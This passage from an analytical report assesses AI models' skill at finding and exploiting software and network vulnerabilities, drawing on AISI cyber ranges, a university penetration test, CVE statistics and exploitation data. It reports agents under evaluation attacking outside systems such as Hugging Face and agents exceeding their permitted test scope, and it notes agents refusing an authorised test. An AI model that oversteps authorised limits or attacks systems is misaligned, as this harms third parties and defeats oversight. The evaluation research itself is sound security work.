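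Veritas has had one success outside these conditions, finding an unknown flaw in the part of Apple's macOS that reads certain 3D files. The flaw received a CVE record. This is partly industry research too, since three of the five authors are affiliated with BynarIO and two of those three list no university post.

With added instructions, Claude Code found five flaws from the source and five from the stripped binaries, a result in the table that Zheng and colleagues don't emphasise. Losing the source didn't obviously hurt it, though the instructions differed and the numbers are tiny. Only two flaws appeared in both sets, both in a small image library. So a model may find different flaws when it reads a binary, and a company that has the source might still benefit from searching the compiled product.

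### Rebuilding whole programs

Turning a binary back into good source code would recover most of what compiling removes. According to Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, researchers at the security company Intezer used AI agents to try this on the workplace chat application Slack, Apple's file manager Finder, and TinyTurla-NG, malware that gives attackers hidden access to a computer.

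The figures are clearest for the malicious program. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of source code, which compiled into a program nearly the same size as the original. A comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and rated the two programs 92.8% similar. Intezer acknowledges that this measures the programs' structure, and it checked their behaviour separately by comparing a readable translation of each function's machine code with the original's.

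This supports Intezer's argument that companies can no longer rely on compiling to keep their code private. It is weaker evidence about finding vulnerabilities, which Intezer didn't test. A rebuilt Jamlabel could print every normal label correctly but reserve space for 64 characters instead of 40. It would pass most comparisons but lack the original's flaw. The agents could also add a flaw that the original didn't have. Anyone searching a reconstruction for vulnerabilities still has to check the results on the original program, as Carlini and colleagues told their model to do.

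Intezer hasn't published how long the work took or what it cost, so its results can't be compared with Forescout's sixfold figure. The rebuilt Finder still has gaps, especially where it depends on other parts of macOS. Intezer recommends that companies encrypt and obfuscate their code, which it says makes the job harder for AI agents. The programs in the Veritas test had no such protection.

Slack was the most striking case, because the rebuilt application worked well enough for the researchers to add a feature that suggests text as the user types. But Slack also needs a server, which nobody outside the company can download. The agents studied Slack's documentation and the real application's network traffic, then wrote a substitute server that lets the rebuilt application run. Because the agents wrote its permission checks themselves, they may differ from Slack's. If Slack's real server failed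 to check who may read a message, searching the substitute would probably not reveal it.

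## Networks: test ranges, a live university network and the incidents of 2026

Outsiders can't download an organisation's network, just as they can't download Slack's server. A network is also harder to search than a single program because an intruder doesn't know at first what is on it.

Suppose Jamlabel's makers have an office with a receptionist's laptop, a file server, a computer that handles web orders, and a forgotten old machine in the storeroom. Someone who gets into the laptop must first discover the other three. The storeroom machine still accepts an administrator's password from five years ago, and the same password opens the file server. The weakness is in the configuration, meaning how people set up the machines, rather than in a programmer's mistake.

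The intruder can tell when a login works but can less easily tell whether a setting is a mistake, since staff may share some access on purpose. Lbath and colleagues leave network configuration out of their survey because, they say, it has no comparable check of correctness. Exploring is also risky, because the intruder has to contact machines to learn what they are, and a receptionist's laptop that suddenly contacts everything in the building may alert a security team.

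Models can find configuration mistakes when a system's owners help them look. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, spent two weeks using several leading models to search a test copy of its own research platform. AISI says it found and fixed several real issues. Its engineers and security staff took part, so the exercise was more like Cloudflare's search of its own code than an attack by an intruder.

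### The 32-step range

AISI's best-known cyber range is The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company with about 20 machines in four sections. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that the agent starts without login details. It has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI estimates that the 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours.

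In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives its average as 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A newer version of the model did better in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | The Last Ones, complete runs | Cooling Tower, complete runs |
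|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | Not given |

With only ten runs, two equally good versions of Mythos Preview would show a gap at least this large on The Last Ones by chance more than a third of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make it more likely that the improvement is real.

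Cooling Tower is a test range built around industrial equipment. In April the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. In May the newer version completed the whole attack three times. But AISI can reset a simulated plant after a mistake, while Forescout's researchers permanently disabled a real controller.

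Small differences in reliability at each step become large differences in completion rate over a long attack. If an agent completed each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones with the same probability *p*, it would finish with probability *p*^32. It would need a *p* of about 96.3% to finish 30% of runs, and about 98.4% to finish 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and agents tend to get stuck at particular ones, but a model can still double its score without a large gain in skill.

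It is also hard to tell which skill an agent lacks when it stalls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says such a stall could come from too little security skill or from an inability to sustain a long plan. A model might therefore be good at finding vulnerabilities and still do badly on a network.

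AISI acknowledges that these ranges are easy in several ways. They have no active defenders, lack defensive tools that real networks often use, and don't penalize a model for setting off alerts. The agent also starts with network access, and the designers arranged the vulnerabilities into a route to the goal. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it access. In May, it still could not say how such skill would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

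### A harder range with no planted route

AISI then built Zero Energy, which removes some of these advantages. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional research company, divided into three separately administered parts. It has signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that automatically protects individual machines. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI says in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it did not intentionally plant any route to the goal.

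This last change matters a great deal. Glazunov and Brand had warned that an exercise always contains a flaw, so the searcher knows that persistence can succeed. On Zero Energy, AISI itself didn't know of a way in.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two did:

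| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

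AISI says the two successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. This is good evidence for the rebuilding hypothesis, at least where a model can keep trying things on a live system for many hours.

A mistake in the range's router set-up gave the models an unplanned head start by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. AISI therefore describes them as having started from "assumed compromise", though still without login details. Real administrators also make such mistakes, so the error made the range easier but not necessarily less realistic. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

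Other conditions also favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or accumulated old systems. Cloud services could make an attack easier or harder, but old systems would probably help an attacker. The NCSC thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

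The 23 successes also all come from one network. They show that the two models can solve Zero Energy reliably, but they are weak evidence of what share of other hardened networks the models could compromise. Testing many different networks would help more than further runs on this one. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University, offers outside researchers eight ranges with 156 internal machines, although no number of artificial networks can represent every real one.

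An earlier evaluation of GPT-6 Astra was more cautious. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, found no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets", though AISI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular's shorter tests were also poor predictors of the result on Zero Energy, AISI's range. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 94% of Irregular's simulated network attacks, only six percentage points below GPT-6 Astra, but never solved Zero Energy.

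### What defenders and alarms change

Zero Energy's automatic protection could block some attacks, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

An invented alarm rate illustrates how much this could matter. Take an agent that finishes The Last Ones in 60% of runs, and suppose that each of the 32 steps has an independent 5% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack. The chance of finishing falls to

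0.6 × 0.95^32 ≈ 0.12.

With a 1% chance per step, it would be about 0.43. A formula like this can't correct AISI's existing scores, because they come from agents that had no reason to be quiet, and an agent that expected a penalty might work more quietly.

Irregular tested evasion separately and found almost no progress. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on evasion tasks and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, while scores for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. Models that are good at finding a way into a network therefore don't seem to be equally good at staying unnoticed.

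*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers with and without an active defender. Without one, their success rates were between 41% and 100% on several groups of ranges. Opus 4.6 then defended two simulated organisations. On a military intelligence network, it contained the attack completely in 48 minutes, and the attacker took none of the 15 machines. On a company network, the attacker still got in, but it needed three times as long and took 45% fewer machines.

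Both results are encouraging for defenders, particularly because the researchers hadn't tuned the defender's instructions to either network. But two scenarios are too few to estimate the typical effect. Defending may also be easier in a simulation, which usually has few ordinary users, so most unusual activity comes from the attacker. On a real network, employees also regularly set off alarms by doing things like forgetting passwords and installing odd programs.

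### A live university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared agents with professional testers on the computer science networks of a large research university. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones they used. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, seven of which were reachable from the internet. The machines ranged from ordinary servers to small connected devices, and the university required regular scans and security updates.

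The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They also ran six existing agent set-ups and two versions of ARTEMIS, their own new scaffold. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, which can investigate several machines at once, and a separate component checks reports before submitting them. The comparison covers ARTEMIS's first ten hours of work.

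| Participant | Reports | Valid reports | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 97% |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 80% |

Claude Code and another agent refused the task, and a third stalled while exploring the network, so none of these three reported anything.

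Lin and colleagues rank the better version of ARTEMIS second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, using a score that gives more weight to severe and technically difficult findings. By number of valid findings alone, that version came third, behind two people who each had 13. The widely quoted cost of $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, is for ARTEMIS with GPT-5, which came seventh. The version ranked second overall cost $59 an hour.

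The professionals' 69 valid reports covered 49 different vulnerabilities. Even if all nine of ARTEMIS's valid findings were among those 49, it found only

9 / 49 ≈ 18%

of them. This is an upper limit on its recall, because the network may have had many flaws that nobody found. The best individual professional found 13 of the 49, or about 27%, so the low figure mostly reflects the size of the network and the short time available. A high place in the ranking is still a long way from having searched the network thoroughly.

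The study also supports the tooling hypothesis. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in the simpler CyAgent scaffold, a difference Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. On the university network, the same model scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. The simpler agents mostly reported what an ordinary scanner would find, and some stopped early, including Codex, which finished in under 20 minutes. A scaffold that adds little on a short puzzle may matter much more on a network with thousands of machines, but one run of each isn't enough to establish how much more.

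#### What the agents missed

ARTEMIS struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a flaw that let them control a Windows machine through a point-and-click web page. ARTEMIS found the same page but reported only minor faults in its settings before moving on. It also mistook being sent back to a login page for a successful login and reported that default passwords had worked, an error that a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. ARTEMIS had the live responses it needed, but they helped only as far as it could interpret them.

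ARTEMIS's reliance on text helped at least once. The professionals all missed a vulnerability in an old server because modern browsers would not open the server's page. Both versions of ARTEMIS reached the page without a browser and exploited the flaw.

Lin and colleagues later gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed. It found each of them in at least one trial, which suggests it could carry out the attacks but had trouble recognising where to look. With the vaguest hints, it usually reported something less important on the same machine. Fang and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 also depended on descriptions of the vulnerabilities. An intruder on a network of 8,000 machines rarely gets such help.

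#### Why permission made it easier

Each participant received a student-level account and a list of the systems in scope, so none had to break in without an account or work out which machines belonged to the university. The IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have stopped, whereas an unannounced attacker could have lost access at that point. The study therefore measures how well agents find flaws on a real network, but it barely measures how well they avoid being caught.

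A researcher watched every agent and could end its session, while a member of the IT staff monitored the network. This supervision protected the university, and no agent went out of scope, but the study therefore can't show how agents behave when nobody is ready to step in.

Testing with permission also meant following rules that forbade disruptive attacks, which a criminal might have used. The test lasted ten hours, whereas professional tests usually last one to two weeks, and more time could have helped both sides.

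### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Lbath and colleagues say the agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. In August, OpenAI published *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which confirmed its agents' involvement, and METR, which evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation. Also in July, agents in a test by AISI went beyond the test's permitted scope. AISI had run seven models 122 times in total, and OpenAI says AISI identified 19 such events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

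The Hugging Face case shows that agents can succeed against a working company that hadn't prepared its systems for them. It doesn't give a success rate, because nobody has counted the failed attempts. It is also unclear what counts as one attempt, since METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. AISI's tests have a known total of 122 runs, but they measured how often agents strayed from their task, not how often agents succeed when they try to break into an unprepared network.

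## What reached software owners and public vulnerability records

Each case so far concerns one system or a limited set of targets. If AI skill at finding vulnerabilities carries over widely, there should also be evidence of it in reports to software owners, public CVE records and catalogues of flaws that attackers have used.

In a November 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, Lbath and colleagues collected more than 50,000 sources on what AI systems can do, graded the most relevant results, and compared them with a decade of public records.

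### How the preprint grades results

| Scale | What it measures | Main levels |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, A0 to A5 | How much of the work a person still does | At A4 the agent finishes the task on a given target without help. At A5 it also chooses its targets. |
| Correctness, C0 to C3 | Precision | At C1 most results are right. At C2 they are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time. C3 is the same on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. |
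| Evidence, E1 to E3 | Who vouches for the result | E1 is the developer's own report, E2 adds details that others can check, and E3 is independent confirmation. |

Lbath and colleagues conclude that by November 2026 agents had found and validated vulnerabilities in real software unattended (A4) and with expert precision (C2). This includes agents running on models whose weights anyone can download. Claude Mythos Preview reached C3 because of its 90.6% confirmation rate.

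"Unattended" describes only the search, so a person can check the results afterwards without lowering the grade. "Expert" describes only precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. An agent that reports ten flaws in a program with 500 counts as expert on this scale if nine of the ten are real, even though it missed 491.

AI agents also did much of the grading. The two authors who checked them first agreed with the autonomy level the agents assigned in only 10 of 16 categories. They then wrote down their rules, had the agents regrade everything, and agreed in 15 of 16. The second figure somewhat overstates the agents' grading ability, since they were by then following the authors' rules. But the authors checked every result in the final list against its sources.

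### What kinds of target the grades cover

The preprint covers binaries, firmware and running web services as well as source code, but it doesn't grade them separately. Each category's grade is the highest level that any system reached on any kind of target, so one strong result on open-source code can set the grade for every kind of target.

Appendix C of the preprint lists 128 graded results with their sources. Of these, 79 concern finding or validating vulnerabilities and 49 concern patches. Judging by the titles of the cited works, about 23 of the 79 (29%) at least partly involve compiled apps, firmware or running services, and none of the 49 patch results do. The 23 come from about ten separate works or incidents, because the preprint repeats a result for each level of public access. XBOW's HackerOne record accounts for four of the 23.

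These ten include the first result at expert precision without human help, from August 2025. A system searched Android apps, which reach users in compiled form, and 97% of the zero-days it reported held up. This is evidence that the skill carries over beyond source code, but the preprint grades it E2, meaning nobody independent had confirmed it. Android apps are also usually easier to decompile than the stripped binaries in the Veritas test.

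Precision looks much lower on device firmware. Forescout's system had a precision of 32%, which would fall below the preprint's lowest passing grade if all the system's initial findings counted as results. So the finding of expert precision is well supported for readable code, but it can't be applied to every target the preprint covers.

### A year of record growth

Organisations published 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly count almost quadrupled from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. The ten-month total for 2026 exceeded the 57,600 to 79,680 records that TechTarget's *News brief* had forecast for the whole year by extending the trend of previous years.

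It is harder to show that AI caused the increase. Lbath and colleagues found an AI system named as the finder in 268 records in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. If the 268 cover a full year, these records account for at least

(2,290 - 268) / (89,749 - 39,638) ≈ 4%

of the increase. The true share is probably far higher, because most records don't name a tool. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google's threat intelligence researchers point out that CVE records have no standard label for AI. The records therefore date the surge well but say little about its cause.

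Part of the growth in published records could come from changed reporting habits. Software companies sometimes fix flaws without publishing a record, so the total would rise if they began publishing records for more of their fixes. TechTarget cites experts who thought the growth in 2025 probably reflected more thorough reporting, not only greater risk.

That explanation fits 2026 less well, because the share of flaws rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. If companies had merely started to record minor fixes, the share should have fallen. It also rose among the same organisations and the same kinds of flaw. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the faulty code, severe flaws at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. But they could date only 2 to 3% of records outside the Linux kernel, and severity ratings depend partly on judgement.

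### Did the owners of the code gain most?

Some organisations issue CVE records for their own software. Others, such as bug bounty companies, issue them for other people's. Records of the first kind rose 2.8 times in 2026, while those from third-party issuers rose 1.6 times. If *v* is the number that owners issued in the first ten months of 2025, then

2.8*v* + 1.6(39,638 - *v*) = 89,749,

which gives a *v* of about 22,000. Owner-issued records therefore rose by about 40,000, or roughly four-fifths of the whole increase.

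This reversed a trend that began in 2022, in which third-party records grew faster. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most from AI so far because they had access to the code throughout. If they are right, the records would be large-scale evidence that being able to read the code matters.

The issuer of a record is not always the one who found the flaw, which weakens this inference. When an outside researcher reports a flaw in Chrome, Google issues the record, and the preprint counts it as the owner's. The preprint also doesn't treat hosting services as third parties. GitHub, which hosts open-source projects that anyone can read, is one of six issuers behind two-thirds of the increase. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) put the growth in GitHub's records at 476% by mid-May. Outsiders may have found many of the flaws GitHub recorded.

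The credits in the records support this doubt. They name 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or organisations not named in any earlier record since 2018. However, only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and companies may well leave out their own staff. If they do, the credits overstate the share of finders from outside those companies.

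One of these newcomers was a reporter who says he is better with words than code. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes using two free models to find a flaw in a plugin that more than 40,000 WordPress sites use. The flaw lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. The work took six hours, and a third party validated the flaw within a day. Otto didn't own the plugin, but he could install it and read all its code.

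The inference is stronger for companies that keep their code private. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October update, up from a record of nearly 1,000 in September, and that the company credits AI-driven searches for the volume. Outsiders can't read most of Microsoft's code. Mozilla's code is public, yet outsiders reported only 41 of the 423 security bugs it fixed in April. But these owners also have test systems, engineers and budgets, so their success doesn't show how much access to source code helps on its own.

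Public vulnerability records are least complete for websites. Google's researchers note that when AI finds a flaw in an online service, the company running the service often fixes it without requesting a CVE record, since customers have nothing to install. An AI could therefore find thousands of flaws on live websites with little effect on the public count.

### Why so many reports remain unfixed

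Lbath and colleagues also compared how many reports led to a fix:

| Source of the reports | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI system | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, Google's human researchers, 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| syzbot, which fuzzes the Linux kernel, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | About 1,900 | 25% |
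| Patch the Planet, run by Trail of Bits | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly to maintainers | About 3,200 | 5% |

The last column does not measure accuracy. According to Anthropic's figures, the outside firms confirmed about 94% of the findings they reviewed, but maintainers had fixed only a quarter of the reports those firms reviewed, so most of the unfixed reports must describe real bugs.

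Delay explains some of the gap. Suppose every report is real, reports arrive evenly over six months, and each takes four months to fix. At the end of the six months, maintainers would have fixed only the reports from the first two months, or 33%. Four months is realistic, because vendors in the Zero Day Initiative, a large disclosure programme, took a median of 96 to 119 days in every year since 2016. The patched share of Anthropic's reports rose from 97 of 1,596 (6%) by late May to 629 of 5,087 (12%) by early November, even though thousands of new reports arrived in between.

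Some real bugs will never be fixed because the maintainer has no time or sees no danger in them. This problem predates AI bug-finding. Syzbot reports kernel errors that a fuzzer has observed, yet developers fixed only 26% of them within 90 days.

The 5% for reports sent directly may partly reflect lower accuracy, because no firm had screened out false reports. Those reports may also be newer or less severe, so we can't calculate a precision rate from the gap between 5% and 25%. Big Sleep's 94% likewise comes from a small set of selected reports. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in too many ways to attribute the gaps to how each one sends its reports.

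A fix doesn't prove that the report caused it. VulnCheck noticed that some patches in Anthropic's public ledger were older than the reports they matched. The maintainers may have found those flaws themselves, or somebody else may have reported them first, as AISLE did with one in OpenSSL.

#### How curl's reports changed

The curl project shows how quickly the accuracy of reports can change. In July 2025, its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, complained that most of the AI-written reports he received were invalid, and that year the project confirmed only about 5% of all reports. According to Lbath and colleagues, by October 2026 he was describing many high-quality reports, mostly of low or medium severity.

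Stenberg made both judgements, so a looser standard probably doesn't explain the change. Better models and scaffolds probably account for much of it. But curl also ended its bug bounty in January 2026, and without the chance of payment, people had less reason to send worthless reports. Stenberg's later description also doesn't include a confirmation rate to compare with the 5%.

Anyone can read and run curl's code, so the change is evidence of progress on open-source software. It provides almost no evidence about targets that outsiders can't inspect this way, but it makes the old complaint that AI reports are mostly junk look badly out of date.

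### Attacks on flaws that AI found

Few of the vulnerabilities that AI has helped find are known to have been exploited. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributes 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery and reports confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. The list combines VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity's record of Project Glasswing findings with data from a research group at Berkeley, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. By VulnCheck's count, Glasswing's more than 23,000 findings had led to 126 published CVE records and one confirmed attack.

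VulnCheck's rate for all vulnerabilities was 1.4%. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about 15 of the 1,061, so the difference is far too small to be meaningful. The two rates are also calculated on different bases. The 1.4% divides the 495 flaws newly found to be under attack, some of them old, by the number of new records. Many of the AI-found flaws were recent, and attackers may still exploit them.

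VulnCheck's 1.3% exploitation rate for AI-found flaws can't be compared directly with other organisations' overall rates. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, or 0.23% of those disclosed. Comparing the two rates would make AI-found flaws look almost six times as likely to be exploited, but much of the gap may come from differences in what each organisation counts as exploitation.

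More importantly, the 14 attacks exploited flaws that AI had helped somebody find, often a defender, so they don't measure attackers' skill with AI. For example, Hacktron's AI agent discovered a critical flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within a week. These groups may not have needed AI, because Hacktron had already found the flaw.

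### The time from disclosure to attack

If attackers were using AI to attack faster, the gap between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use should shrink. Lbath and colleagues measured this with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The median gap between a flaw's CVE record and its listing in the catalogue was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% of flaws were listed on or before the day of their CVE record, and this share showed no trend.

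This seems to conflict with VulnCheck's median, which fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But Lbath and colleagues include only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days, while VulnCheck also counts attacks on much older flaws. The two sources largely agree on early attacks. In VulnCheck's data, the share of flaws exploited by the day of publication fell from about 29% to 23%, and the number exploited within a month stayed at roughly 200. VulnCheck's median may have fallen partly because attackers had so many new flaws to choose from in 2026.

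However, Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to about 18 a month in 2026. Most of the growth came from n-days, flaws that the owner has already disclosed and usually fixed but that remain open on machines without the update. Exploited zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month and reached 22 in August. The latest records in the preprint's timing analysis are from mid-July, so it would have missed any change that began in August.

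### Why known attacks have not kept pace

#### Attackers may lack the skill on real targets

PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that AI helped find in the web language PHP, gives this reading some support. There were millions of attempts to exploit it soon after disclosure in October 2026, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. Confirmed break-ins were much rarer. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* explains that memory layout varies with the PHP version, its extensions and the application, so an exploit built for one website rarely works on the next. In Hacktron's tests, the leading closed models adapted the exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models it tried never succeeded.

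The best-documented success fits the same explanation. Attackers took full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose management pages run PHP. Copies of one product should resemble each other much more than websites do, and an attacker who gets one can practise on it. Researchers saw signs of AI tools on the attackers' server but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

This is evidence that adapting an exploit to an unfamiliar system is hard, but it isn't evidence that AI is bad at finding flaws there. The incidents of July 2026 are evidence that agents can break into unprepared live systems, though attackers may not have models or scaffolds as good as OpenAI's.

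#### Attackers may not need to find new flaws

Attackers can already exploit many known flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Recorded Future (2026), which sells information about threats, found that attackers kept reusing familiar methods on both new and old flaws.

The clearest case of AI attacking without supervision follows this pattern. In November 2026, Google described a server running exploit_agent. The system compares popular web applications before and after a security fix, works out what the fix repaired, then writes and launches an exploit, all without a person's approval. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the server also held data stolen from victims.

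The operator had chosen a task that offers much of what a laboratory provides. The fix gives the model readable code and points towards the flaw, and anyone can install the old version of a popular application to practise on. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports a similar explanation from Google, that an AI studying a fix has far less to read than one searching a whole program for a zero-day. An attacker who can get in this way has little reason to look for a new flaw in a website whose code is hidden, however good the model is.

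#### Defenders may not see the attacks

Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Information Age that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months after they happen. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that suspected Chinese spies exploited a zero-day in VMware's vCenter software for more than two months before a fix appeared.

Defenders rarely learn whether an attacker used AI, even when they notice the attack. Google says current AI attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch, so huge numbers of crude automated attacks are probably not going unnoticed. A careful group that used AI only to find a zero-day would leave no such traces, because the search would take place on its own machines.

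The best-supported explanation for ordinary criminals is that they have little reason to bother with new flaws while known ones are plentiful. For well-funded spies, it is at least as plausible that their attacks stay hidden. Catalogues of exploited flaws can't distinguish either explanation from weak AI skill, because they leave out failed attempts. Honeypots, decoy systems that record everything done to them, do capture failed attempts, but their operators would still need a way to tell which ones came from an AI.
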